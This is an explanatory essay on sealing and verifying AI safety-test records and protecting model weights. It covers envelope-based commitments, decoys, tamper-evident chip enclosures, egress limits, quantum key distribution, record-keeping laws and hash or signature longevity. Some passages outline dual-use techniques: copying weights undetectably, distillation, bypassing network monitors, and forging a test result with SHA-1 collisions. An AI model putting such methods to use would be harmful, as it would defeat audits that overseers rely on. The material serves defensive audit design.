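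Giving two readers matching halves of a document protects against a split view, because they can put the halves together. It fails if one party loses his half, or if both agree to cheat a third person. From 1195 the English royal court therefore wrote land settlements three times on one sheet. Each party took a copy, and the court archived the third, from the bottom of the sheet. A developer, an auditor and an independent witness could each hold a copy of a log head in the same way. The court's copy contained the whole agreement, so the parties could still find out what they had agreed if both lost their copies, whereas the hash in a log head can only show whether a surviving copy of the log is genuine.

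These contracts are the closer precedent for alteration, replacement and split views, because they protected each party from the other and placed evidence with outsiders. They are less helpful for omission, because both parties to a sale knew about it and neither could leave it unrecorded without the other noticing. A developer can run a test with no outsider present. To recreate the Roman arrangement, an examiner would have to be present when the test began or hold something the developer needed to start it.

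A well-kept copy also could not make a contract true. Many of the land settlements in the English court's archive ended lawsuits that were not real disputes. The buyer sued the seller by arrangement so that the court would record the transfer. The judges knew this, so nobody was deceived, but someone who read only the parchment would find three matching copies describing a dispute that never happened.

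## Why reading and copying leave no mark

Witnesses, hashes and matching copies protect a record from people who want to change it, but in 1586 the main danger to Mary, Queen of Scots, came from people who wanted to read her letters. The paper strip that locks a letter tears when a spy opens it, even if the spy doesn't change a word. A hash depends only on a file's contents, so it stays the same however many people read the file.

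The most serious difference between locked letters and sealed AI records is that someone can read and copy a digital file without leaving a mark. A developer wants to keep its models' weights secret, as an auditor does her unused test questions, and both are harmed if a stranger obtains a copy, even if the original file never changes.

### Copying a model in 19 minutes

A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights fills a 140-gigabyte file, which an intruder can copy in just under 19 minutes over a connection that carries one gigabit per second. If the developer then hashes its own file, it gets the same value it published months ago, and an auditor who recomputes the training log finds every entry intact. Both checks are correct, because copying the file changed neither the file nor the log.

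The intruder's copy also has the same hash. When Phelippes copied Mary's letters, his copies lacked her secretaries' handwriting and the slits in the paper, so anyone could tell them from the originals. A digital file has no original in this sense, because examining the bits can't show which copy came first. To move a file to another disk, a computer writes the same bits there and deletes the old ones, and to run a model, it copies the weights into the memory of its chips.

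Many operating systems can record when someone last opened a file. But this record is separate from the file's contents, and an administrator can change it or switch it off. A thief who reads a backup does not change the main copy's record.

For the same reason, deleting one copy proves nothing about the others. If a regulator orders a developer to delete a dangerous model, the developer can wipe a disk in front of witnesses, enter the deletion in a tamper-evident log, and still have the weights on a backup tape. Paper had this problem too. Babington burned Mary's letter, but Phelippes had already copied it. However, Phelippes could copy it only after someone had opened the packet, and a good lock made that difficult to hide.

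A rival may be able to copy a model through its answers, which even a perfect seal on the weight file would not reveal. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of someone else's. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to US agencies, six China-based companies did this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that someone who sends a model enough queries can recover approximate weights or details of its design. It also suggests that a model's refusals might make dangerous abilities harder to copy in this way.

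### What an envelope adds to cryptography

Textbooks often illustrate a commitment as a note in a sealed envelope. Moran and Naor, in *Basing Cryptographic Protocols on Tamper-Evident Seals*, first presented in 2005, point out that this picture is flawed because the person holding the envelope can tear it open early. But if the envelope's maker gets it back, she can tell whether anyone has opened it. They ask what two people who distrust each other could achieve with such envelopes, even if one of them had unlimited computing power.

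The paper defines three kinds of container. In each case, the holder can check whether the seal is intact, opening the container without permission leaves a permanent mark, and only the maker can change the contents and reseal it.

- *Distinguishable envelopes* have something like a serial number on the outside, and anyone can open them.
- *Distinguishable weak locks* also have serial numbers. An honest holder needs the maker to unlock them, but a cheat can break them open.
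- *Indistinguishable weak locks* all look alike when closed, so the holder can shuffle them.

A locked letter is closest to a distinguishable envelope. Besides commitment, Moran and Naor considered two other tasks. In a coin toss, two people at a distance agree on a random result. In an *oblivious transfer*, a sender offers two secrets and the receiver chooses one to learn, without the sender finding out which.

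| Containers available | Possible | Impossible |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Coin toss, commitment, oblivious transfer |
| Distinguishable weak locks | Coin toss | Commitment, oblivious transfer |
| Distinguishable envelopes | Coin toss, commitment | Oblivious transfer |
| Indistinguishable weak locks | Coin toss, commitment, oblivious transfer | None of the three |

"Impossible" here means impossible against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Hash commitments do not contradict the first row, because they work only if nobody has enough computing power to find a collision.

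The commitment with envelopes is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a developer wants to commit to a test result, where 1 means a pass and 0 means a fail.

1. The auditor puts a 0 in two envelopes and a 1 in two others, shuffles them and sends all four to the developer.
2. The developer opens three at random. If it finds 0, 1 and 0, it knows that the last envelope contains a 1.
3. The developer compares its result with the hidden number and tells the auditor only whether they are the same or different. For a pass, it says "same".
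4. To reveal the result later, it announces "pass" and returns the last envelope unopened. The auditor checks the seal, finds the 1 and confirms that "same" was true.

The auditor knows what she put in each envelope, but she doesn't know which one the developer kept until step 4, so she learns nothing from "same". The developer cannot switch to "fail", because it would have to return a sealed envelope containing a 0, and it has torn open both envelopes that contained one.

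The auditor can try to cheat by putting a 0 in three envelopes and a 1 in the fourth. Three times out of four, the developer opens two 0s and the 1, wrongly concludes that the last envelope contains a 1, and reveals its result. Otherwise it opens three 0s and catches her. Moran and Naor prove that repeating the procedure can make her chance of success as small as the developer likes.

With distinguishable weak locks, commitment fails because the sender can work out everything an honest receiver knows about her hidden value. Either he knows enough to identify it, or what he knows is consistent with both values and she can later reveal whichever she prefers. Oblivious transfer similarly fails with distinguishable envelopes because the sender can inspect the ones that come back, assume the receiver opened the rest, and tell which secret he learned. If closed containers all look alike, the receiver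 can shuffle them before returning them to hide which ones he opened.

Two parties can use oblivious transfer to compute any function of their private data, so in principle an auditor could score a developer's model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. But Moran and Naor acknowledge that even their simpler procedures need too many containers for most practical uses.

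The commitment procedure also depends on which side can open and reseal envelopes undetectably. An auditor with this skill gains nothing, because she filled the envelopes herself. A developer with it could look inside all four and later return whichever suited it. Moran and Naor left open whether a commitment could withstand a sender with this skill. In *Several Weak Bit-Commitments Using Seal-Once Tamper-Evident Devices*, Boureanu and Vaudenay (2012) constructed commitments that place their strength on the sender's side.

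Moran and Naor know of no way to build any of these containers from messages alone. Nobody can build the envelope that way, because if it were a string of bits that its holder could open unaided, he could copy the string, open the copy and return the original untouched. A substitute for the letterlock therefore needs special hardware, a trusted party or some restriction on where the bits can go.

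They also describe a use that suits envelopes better than Mary's did. One person sends another a series of random bits in sealed containers, and the two use the bits that arrive unopened as a secret key. Henri III would have learned from a torn strip on Mary's letter that someone might already know her secrets, but people who find a torn container of random bits lose almost nothing, because they can throw those bits away before using them.

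### Five substitutes for a torn strip

Each of the following does part of the job of a paper lock.

| Substitute | What it does | Whom an outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Access log | Records reading by the normal route | The storage system's administrators |
| Encryption with keys held in hardware | Makes a copied file useless | The chip's maker and whoever guards the chip |
| Limit on outgoing traffic | Caps how much a thief can take over the network | Whoever installs and guards the network equipment |
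| Decoy records | Reveal that someone has opened or used a secret | Whoever plants the decoys |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Reveals that someone has opened the hardware | The enclosure's maker and its inspector |

An access log records who opened the weights, when, and how much they read. If the log has a hash chain and outside witnesses, a thief cannot remove the entry unnoticed. But the log covers only requests made through the software that writes it, so it would not record reads from a disk that someone has taken out of the machine. A theft may also look routine, because servers load the weights whenever they start. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable state attackers, would require two people to authorise critical operations involving the most sensitive models, so a dishonest administrator would need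 an accomplice.

Encryption can make a copy of the weights useless, though it doesn't reveal the copying. Under the draft standard, the weights arrive at an AI chip encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only after it has blocked the rest of the computer from reading its memory. The keys sit in a separate part of the chip that the computer cannot reach. Thiergart and colleagues say current commercial chips fall short of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on a separate processor, and commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attacks. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system encrypts every link between the 72 graphics chips and 36 processors in a rack. This should stop someone from reading data by tapping the cables, but not from extracting a key from a chip.

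Because of that risk, Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, check where a chip is without using keys. They identify it by its physical characteristics, and in small tests they recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

A developer can also restrict how fast data leaves a data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave, a thief cannot have taken more than 10 gigabytes over the network, whatever method he used. The 140-gigabyte file would take 19 minutes to leave at one gigabit per second, but 13 days at one megabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if nobody notices the attempt. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) says Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic.

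The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. A company whose models produce a trillion tokens a day for customers sends out about four terabytes of text daily, at roughly four bytes per token. This is nearly 30 times the size of the 140-gigabyte file, so a daily limit high enough to serve the customers would also let a thief send out the whole file. The draft standard is mainly for models that a company uses internally for AI research, where much less data has to leave.

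*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests two ways to tighten the limit. The developer can compress its model's answers before sending them, since text compresses well and weights generally do not. It could also have its strongest model send only very short answers to a weaker model, which would write the full text for the customer. But in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) warn that a thief may be able to compress weights much further than ordinary users do, so the developer should not base its limit on the weights' full file size.

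A network limit also does not stop an employee from carrying a disk out of the building, and it cannot protect a small secret. A set of 1,000 test questions of 1,000 characters each is about one megabyte, which someone could send out in eight seconds even at one megabit per second.

Hashing the traffic instead of the file can help here. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose attaching devices to every wire between a data centre and the outside world to hash all the data that passes. An auditor can later pick some of the hashes and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility to be examined. The proposal is meant for checking compliance with international agreements, but it could also expose a large transfer that the operator cannot explain. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted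 Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* cautions that such devices are useful only if they catch all or almost all of the communication. A thief could avoid them by using a single unmonitored cable.

### Decoys and marked copies

Decoys suit small secrets better. A developer can store a file that looks like model weights but that no program needs. Servers open the real weights all the time, but anyone who opens the decoy is either making a mistake or looking for something to steal.

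An auditor can plant decoys among her test questions, such as ten multiple-choice questions about places that don't exist, each with four options and a "correct" answer picked at random. A model that has never seen her answer key would match all ten about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576). If the developer's model matches all ten, it has almost certainly trained on the key. She should publish a commitment to the decoys beforehand, as she would for her other questions.

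Unlike most of these substitutes, this method doesn't require her to trust the developer. But it detects only one use of the stolen questions. It would miss a developer that reads them and writes similar practice questions without using her key.

Brown and colleagues recommend a comparable measure for weights. The developer hides a faint pattern, called a forensic watermark, in them. If a stolen copy turns up, the pattern shows where it came from. A hash could also identify the file, but a thief can prevent a match by changing a single bit. A good watermark survives moderate changes to the weights.

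If the developer gives each authorised copy a different watermark, it can also find out which copy leaked. The copies would then have different hashes, so the log would need an entry for each. The watermark helps only after someone finds the stolen model, so a thief who runs it privately may never be caught.

### Enclosures for AI chips

A sealed case around a chip is the closest modern relative of the letterlock, because it responds when someone opens it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare several designs:

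- A *tamper-evident* enclosure has seals or similar features for an inspector to check.
- A *tamper-responsive* enclosure has powered sensors, such as a fine wire mesh whose electrical resistance changes if someone drills through it. It then erases its secrets or destroys the chip, for example by discharging a capacitor into it.
- An enclosure with a *physically unclonable function* measures tiny irregularities in its own wall and computes a key from them. Damage to the wall changes the measurements, so the enclosure can no longer produce the key.

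The last design is an enclosure that combines the corner wedge's irreproducible material with the Time Trap's vanishing secret. Unlike the Time Trap, it needs no battery, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that it still protects the chip when the power is off. Petrie and Aarne point out that computing the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, and that an attacker with the right probes might read the key from the chip's wiring while the chip is using it.

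Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is sufficient for checking what a developer has already done, because a developer that cheats on a large scale has to open many enclosures without anyone noticing. This argument depends on how reliably the inspector recognises opened enclosures. If a developer has opened 1 per cent of its enclosures, an inspector who examines 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that was opened. If she recognises only half of the opened enclosures she examines, her chance of catching the developer falls to 78 per cent.

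An enclosure around one chip is hard to get into but has to let up to 1,200 watts of heat escape, which may mean passing air through metal foam or running coolant pipes through the wall. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to build but has to be opened whenever a chip inside needs repair. If each chip had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, an enclosure with 72 chips would have a 52 per cent chance of containing at least one failure. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that nobody has to open it.

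The largest enclosure is the building. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes tamper-evident security cameras that outsiders could check, along with verifiable controls on who enters.

It is unclear how well any of this would withstand a government. Petrie and Aarne knew of four devices with the highest rating under the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think state attackers could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. The lack of public breaks is also less reassuring because the makers reveal little about their designs.

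Estimates vary on when suitable enclosures might be ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of chips that destroy themselves when someone tampers with them as medium, with a timescale of one to five years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies major technical challenges. Protection built into chips would take longer to spread, because older chips stay in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that protected chips would replace the others in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work.

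An enclosure also protects only against physical intrusion. Someone can copy the weights through the chip's network connection without breaking anything. Thiergart and colleagues therefore combine physical protection with encryption, limits on traffic and rules about staff. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* similarly doesn't rely solely on seals, unclonable functions or hardware keys. Such combinations make secret copying much harder, but they cannot show that nobody copied the weights before the protection was in place.

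### Messages that reading disturbs

There is one kind of message that an eavesdropper cannot read without risking a visible change. Bennett and Brassard (2020), in *Quantum cryptography*, a reissue of their 1984 paper, describe how two people can agree on a secret key by sending single photons, or particles of light. The method, now known as BB84, works as follows:

1. Alice chooses a random bit for each photon and one of two codes, also at random. In the first code, horizontal polarisation means 0 and vertical means 1. In the second, the two diagonal directions mean 0 and 1.
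2. Bob measures each photon, choosing one of the codes at random. If he chooses Alice's code, he gets her bit. If he chooses the other, his answer is random.
3. They announce which codes they used, but not the bits, and keep only the photons for which their codes matched.
4. They reveal a random sample of the remaining bits to each other. If the sample agrees, they use the rest as the key. If not, they discard everything and start again.

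An eavesdropper who intercepts a photon doesn't know its code. Measuring it with the wrong code gives her a random answer and erases the original polarisation. She can't copy the photon and wait for the codes to be announced, because quantum mechanics rules out cloning unknown photons.

Suppose she measures every photon and sends Bob a replacement based on her answer. She picks the wrong code half of the time. In those cases Bob's answer is random even though he used Alice's code, so it is wrong half of the time. Overall, a quarter of the bits that Alice and Bob compare will disagree. The chance that 50 compared bits all happen to agree is

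0.75⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0000006

or less than one in a million.

The eavesdropper can lower her risk of detection by intercepting fewer photons. If she intercepts one in ten, only 2.5 per cent of the compared bits will be wrong, and she has a 28 per cent chance of going undetected when Alice and Bob compare 50 bits. But she learns only about a twentieth of the key, and if they compare 500 bits instead, her chance falls to about three in a million. Real equipment also makes errors, so Alice and Bob have to decide how many to tolerate.

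As with Moran and Naor's random bits in sealed containers, the users discover interference before they have entrusted anything to the key. But the errors, like a torn strip, are evidence only to the people who find them. Bennett and Brassard note that their method doesn't provide signatures or a way to settle disputes before a judge, so it would not help an auditor prove to a court that someone had been listening. Alice and Bob also need to know that their public messages come from each other, because an eavesdropper who could impersonate each of them to the other would go unnoticed.

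None of this protects an ordinary weight file. The photons are hard to copy because an eavesdropper doesn't know which code Alice used for each one. The bits on a disk all use the same known code, and a computer can read them any number of times without disturbing them. Running the model depends on this, because the chips read the weights again for every token it produces.

A developer could use a quantum link to send weights between two buildings, with the photons supplying a key to encrypt the file. To keep the file secret from an attacker with unlimited computing power, the key must be as long as the file. At a million key bits per second, producing a key for a file of 1.12 trillion bits would take 13 days. A short key for a conventional cipher would be more practical. With either key, the receiving computer has to decrypt the weights before using them, and a thief with access to that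 computer can copy them without touching the link.

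## Whether a sealed record still counts years later

A sealed record of a safety test may not matter until long after the test, when a model has done harm and someone asks what its developer knew. By then the developer may have deleted the file, or nobody may have the right to see it. If an auditor sees it and finds a mismatch, that matters only if a court or regulator acts on it. Rome dealt with this last problem by denying legal force to tablets without the required threading. No AI law does the same for unsealed test records.

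### Duties to keep records

Most of the new laws require developers to write things down or show them to someone, which is different from requiring that later changes be detectable.

| Law or agreement | Applies from | Duty to keep or disclose records | Duty to make changes detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Originally 2 August 2026 (see below) | Automatic logs for at least six months, technical documentation for ten years | None |
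| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Up-to-date documentation of training, testing and evaluation results | None |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, unredacted originals for five years | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Not part of these duties |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 2027, with audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit | Not part of the audit duty, though an auditor could ask for it |
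| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026, auditors due by 31 December | Voluntary outside audits | None so far |

The EU's logging rules cover AI systems in sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants. Under a postponement the European Commission proposed in November 2025, the rules would take effect by 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and by 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices. The logs record how a system behaves in use, so they would not show how its developer trained it. Logs kept for only six months could also be gone before a harm that takes a year to surface is noticed.

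The duty to document general-purpose models is closer to what an auditor needs, but developers must keep the documentation up to date, which means rewriting it. Unless a developer also keeps and hashes the old versions, nobody can tell whether an update was honest.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach behind SB 53, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check it. SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets from what it publishes, but the developer must describe each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. The law does not require the developer to publish a hash of the full text on the day of publication, though doing so would take almost no effort. Without that hash, an official who asks for the full text in the fourth year has to trust that it has not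 changed.

SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue. A well-sealed log could prove that a statement was false, so a developer that expects to make false statements has a reason not to keep such a log.

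The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further on records. It would have required developers to keep enough information for a third party to repeat their safety tests, and to keep it until five years after the model went out of use. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists frameworks and incident reports as the main duties. Instructions for repeating a test can partly replace a seal, because a rerun may expose a false score even if someone has rewritten the original record.

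Illinois requires large AI developers to undergo an annual audit, which the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls the first such requirement in any state. But the auditor may be reading records up to twelve months old, which the developer could have revised undetected unless log heads were sent outside the company in the meantime.

The White House accord could fill this gap sooner. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) gives 31 January 2027 as the date for minimum standards on internal controls. Those standards could include sending log heads to outside witnesses, though the accord is voluntary and a company that ignored the standards would not break the law.

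### What a hash proves in court

Before a US federal court considers a document, the party offering it must show that it is what the party claims. Since December 2017, Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14) has let a party do this for copied data with a written certificate from a qualified person, who normally compares the hash of the copy with the hash of the source. That person does not have to testify unless the other side raises a serious challenge.

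A technician's certification shows that the copy matched the source on the day of copying. Suppose a developer recorded 930 refusals in 2027 and changed the figure to 990 in 2028. A technician who copies the file in 2031 will correctly certify that the copy matches the source. To expose the change, the auditor also needs the log head from 2027 and someone who can explain where that log head has been since.

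Rule 902(13) covers computer-generated records if a qualified person certifies that the system produces accurate results, so an evaluation log might qualify. The drafting committee noted that certifying a spreadsheet shows only that it came from the computer, so an opponent can still argue that its contents are unreliable. For an evaluation log, the opponent could ask who chose the questions, who marked the answers and how many runs went unrecorded.

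A developer's log is easier to use against the developer than in its favour. Federal courts generally exclude out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert, but this hearsay rule exempts a party's own statements when an opponent offers them. A developer that offers its own log usually has to rely on the exception for routine business records, which does not apply if the opponent shows that the record is untrustworthy. A seal can help an honest developer rebut the charge that it altered the log before the trial, but not the charge that the entry was false from the start.

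A log head can also help when a record is missing. If a company destroys electronic evidence that it should have kept for a lawsuit, intending to deprive the other side of it, a federal judge may tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company. The head and a short inclusion proof can show that the record once existed, but the other side would have to prove the company's intent in some other way.

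Since 2024, EU law has given more weight to *qualified electronic ledgers*, which approved and supervised providers run. Courts presume that the records in them are intact and in the right order. To qualify, a ledger must make any later change immediately detectable, a duty the AI Act does not impose. This duty applies to the companies that offer such ledgers, and no AI developer has to use one. A separate presumption covers the date and time on a qualified time-stamp.

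A European court cannot refuse to consider a record kept in an ordinary hash chain merely because it is electronic or the ledger is unqualified, but the party relying on the record has to prove that it is intact. If the ledger is qualified, the opponent has to prove that something went wrong, for example that a thief had the provider's signing key.

Neither presumption makes an entry true or a log complete. Vermont's law on blockchain records presumes that they are authentic but explicitly excludes the truth of their contents from that presumption. A court could therefore accept every entry in a developer's ledger as genuine and still hear evidence that the model refused 930 requests instead of the 990 recorded.

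### Collisions in an old hash function

These rules also depend on the hash or signature still being reliable on the day of the trial. SHA-1, a 160-bit hash function from 1995, was once the usual choice. Finding a collision, meaning two different files with the same hash, would take about 2⁸⁰ attempts by trial and error. In 2005 researchers found a faster theoretical method. *The First Collision for Full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) then presented two different PDF files with the same hash, found with about 2⁶³ computations, more than 100,000 times fewer than trial and error would take.

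Those two files had to begin the same way. In *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (2020), Leurent and Peyrin removed this restriction and estimated the cost at about $45,000 in rented computing. With their method, a developer could start one record with "930 of 1,000" and another with "990 of 1,000", then compute blocks of meaningless data that give both records the same hash. The developer could hide these blocks well in a record that already contains random numbers or an image.

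One pair of records with the same hash would be enough to corrupt a whole chain. Each later hash depends on the earlier record only through that record's hash, so every later head would match both versions of the record. The developer could publish its heads on time for years, then choose during a lawsuit which result to reveal.

An old SHA-1 hash can still be useful evidence. Nobody has publicly shown how to take a given file and find a different one with the same SHA-1 hash, so an intruder still cannot replace a record that an honest person wrote. A hash printed in a newspaper in 1998 probably still binds its author, who would have had to prepare a collision by then. A SHA-1 hash published in 2026 does not bind an author who can pay $45,000 to compute a collision. The auditor therefore needs to know when the hash was published as well as which function produced it.

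### Forging a signature after the fact

Digital signatures hold up less well over time than hashes. Most signatures in use today depend on RSA or elliptic curves, and both rely on a mathematical problem to prevent people from working out the secret key from the public one. For RSA, the problem is finding the two prime numbers whose product appears in the public key. Banerjee, Reddy.K and colleagues explain in *Post-Quantum Cryptography for Engineers* that a large quantum computer, which nobody has built, could solve both problems. It might break a common size of RSA key in hours or even seconds, depending on assumptions about error correction.

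Suppose that in 2027 an auditor signs a record stating that a model refused 930 of 1,000 requests, and by 2040 someone can compute her secret key. The forger writes a record with 990 refusals, dates it 2027 and signs it with her key. Both records carry her valid signature, and the date doesn't show which is genuine because the forger could type any date. The developer can also claim that the genuine record is the forgery.

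A time-stamp from 2027 distinguishes the genuine record from the false one only if the forger cannot fake it too. If the time-stamping service signed with a method that has also failed, he can forge a 2027 time-stamp for the false record. But if the genuine record's hash went into a log whose head appeared in a newspaper that year, he would have to make his record match the old head, and the broken signature would not help him do that. The auditor must also have logged every record she signed. Otherwise, the forger can claim that she forgot to log his.

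This danger is easy to miss because most signatures are needed only briefly. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* that a login remains secure if the method is sound when the login takes place. A signature on an archived test, however, has to be sound whenever someone checks it. Their report for the US standards agency NIST, finalised in October 2026, sets out the move to *post-quantum* methods, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) gives 2031 as the federal milestone for signatures and 2035 as the end date for the older methods.

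NIST has a category called "legacy use" for methods that people may use to check old signatures but not to make new ones. A signature that people may still check is not necessarily good evidence, because if the method has been broken, a successful check shows only that somebody could compute the key.

### Renewing a time-stamp

An archive can outlive the methods that first protected it if someone adds new protection before the old fails. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta proposed this in 1992, and *Evidence Record Syntax* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), an internet standard, specifies how to do it. With invented dates, it works like this:

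1. In 2027 the auditor hashes the test record with SHA-256 and sends the hash to a time-stamping service. The service adds the time and signs both. Call the result T₁.
2. In 2031 experts expect the service's signature method to fail within a few years. The auditor checks that T₁ is still valid and saves the certificates needed to prove it. She then hashes T₁ and has a service with a stronger signature method time-stamp the hash, which gives T₂.
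3. In 2045 SHA-256 begins to look weak. This time she has to go back to the test record. She hashes the record, T₁ and T₂ together with a newer function and obtains T₃.
4. In 2050 a court wants to know whether the record is genuine. T₃ shows that the record and both earlier time-stamps existed in 2045, when SHA-256 was still sound. T₂ shows that T₁ existed in 2031, when nobody could forge its signature. T₁ can therefore be trusted, and it dates the record to 2027.

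Step 2 needs only the old time-stamp, but step 3 needs the original data. If the auditor renewed only T₂ in 2045, a forger who later learned to create a different record with the same SHA-256 hash could replace the original, and every time-stamp would still pass.

An auditor has to renew a record's time-stamp before the earlier protection fails, because a later time-stamp cannot restore the lost evidence. If the protection failed in 2044 and she adds a new time-stamp in 2046, it shows only that the record existed in 2046, when a forger could already have made it. She cannot know in advance when the protection will fail, so she should renew early.

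Banerjee and colleagues describe a way to work out how early to start replacing a signature method. They add the years people will rely on a record to the years needed to replace the method. If the sum exceeds the time until someone can break the method, some records will lose their protection while people still need them. For example, if a developer must keep records for ten years and takes four to change its systems, records signed just before the change must last until year 14. If someone can break the method in year 12, those records are exposed for two years.

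Renewal can close this gap for signatures, but not for encrypted files that a thief has already copied, because the owner cannot add new encryption to the thief's copy. The thief can store that copy and wait for a machine that can decrypt it.

Renewing small records takes little work, because a Merkle tree lets one new time-stamp cover millions of them. Weight snapshots take longer at step 3, because someone has to read every byte again. A one-terabyte snapshot takes about 34 minutes at the speed of Garfinkel's 2018 desktop computer, and a thousand would take just over three weeks. Several computers could share the work, but only if the developer has kept the snapshots.

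Whoever does the renewal should want the evidence to survive. A developer has little reason to preserve proof of its own failed tests, and the record-keeping duties in SB 53 do not include renewal. An auditor or witness can renew the time-stamps, but step 3 requires the records themselves, which the developer may not want to hand over. As a compromise, the developer could compute the new hashes and the auditor could check a random sample. This works only while the old hash function is still sound, since otherwise the developer could substitute a second version of a record that has the same old hash.

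### The disclosures of December 2026

When to renew became a more urgent question in the first week of December 2026. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of sensitive US government systems to move faster to post-quantum methods. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the agency also wanted them to be able to replace one algorithm with another easily. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

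The two companies do not name an algorithm in their statement. They describe the weaknesses as mathematical, so a software update to fix a programming mistake would not remove them. The companies say that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both are still moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that neither the companies nor the government has revealed whether the affected methods are weaker than expected or completely broken.

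People have confused these findings with separate papers from Anthropic about lattices, regular grids of points that underlie several post-quantum standards. The lattice papers describe faster quantum attacks on certain lattice problems, but only at sizes far larger than anyone uses. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, concludes that the attacks do not break the standards, though cryptographers should reassess their strength. NIST (2026) examined the papers and remains confident in its standards.

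### Hash chains after the disclosures

No one has said publicly whether the affected methods include hash functions, but they probably don't. SLH-DSA, one of the standards the joint statement describes as unaffected, makes signatures entirely out of hashes. Its approved versions use either SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, or the newer SHA-3 family. If either company could find an input that produces a given SHA-256 hash, SLH-DSA would be seriously weakened. The weaknesses are most likely in older public-key methods such as RSA or elliptic curves.

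The inference is weaker for collisions. SLH-DSA mixes a value that outsiders can't predict into each message before hashing it, so a forger can't prepare a colliding pair in advance. A way to find SHA-256 collisions could therefore let a dishonest developer commit to two test results at once, even if SLH-DSA remained secure. ML-DSA, one of the lattice standards, does need collision resistance, but from a SHA-3 function. Read strictly, the statement is therefore reassuring about collisions in SHA-3 but not in SHA-256. There is no public sign of a problem with SHA-256, and a log can guard against one by storing a SHA-3 hash beside each SHA-256 hash, which adds 32 bytes per entry.

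Older evidence also favours hashes. Quantum computers would speed up the search for an input that matches a given hash, but Banerjee and colleagues explain that dividing the search among 256 of them would make it only 16 times faster than using one. Moody and colleagues did not expect NIST to abandon its main hash functions in the move to post-quantum cryptography.

Results from AI support the same conclusion, though less firmly. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model took 60 hours to find a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed signature method that had survived two years of expert review. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The same model improved attacks on SHA-1 by less than a factor of ten and made similarly small gains against Poseidon, a hash function designed for zero-knowledge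 proofs. Anthropic called the hash results preliminary, so the small gains may partly reflect less effort.

A log built on hashes would therefore probably keep its old entries intact even if today's signatures failed, provided that outsiders had printed or stored its heads. It would lose proof of who vouched for each head. Witnesses that countersign heads with elliptic-curve keys should switch to a post-quantum method, or add a post-quantum signature and have readers require both. Moody and colleagues accept such *dual signatures* as a hedge, although they make the software more complicated.

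SLH-DSA suits log heads well. Its signatures are about 8 to 50 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature. That size is a burden for a busy website but trivial for a log that signs one head an hour. SLH-DSA also relies only on a hash function, which the log already needs for its chain. If the hash function fails, the chain and the signatures fail together, so a cautious log keeper might pair SLH-DSA with a lattice signature.

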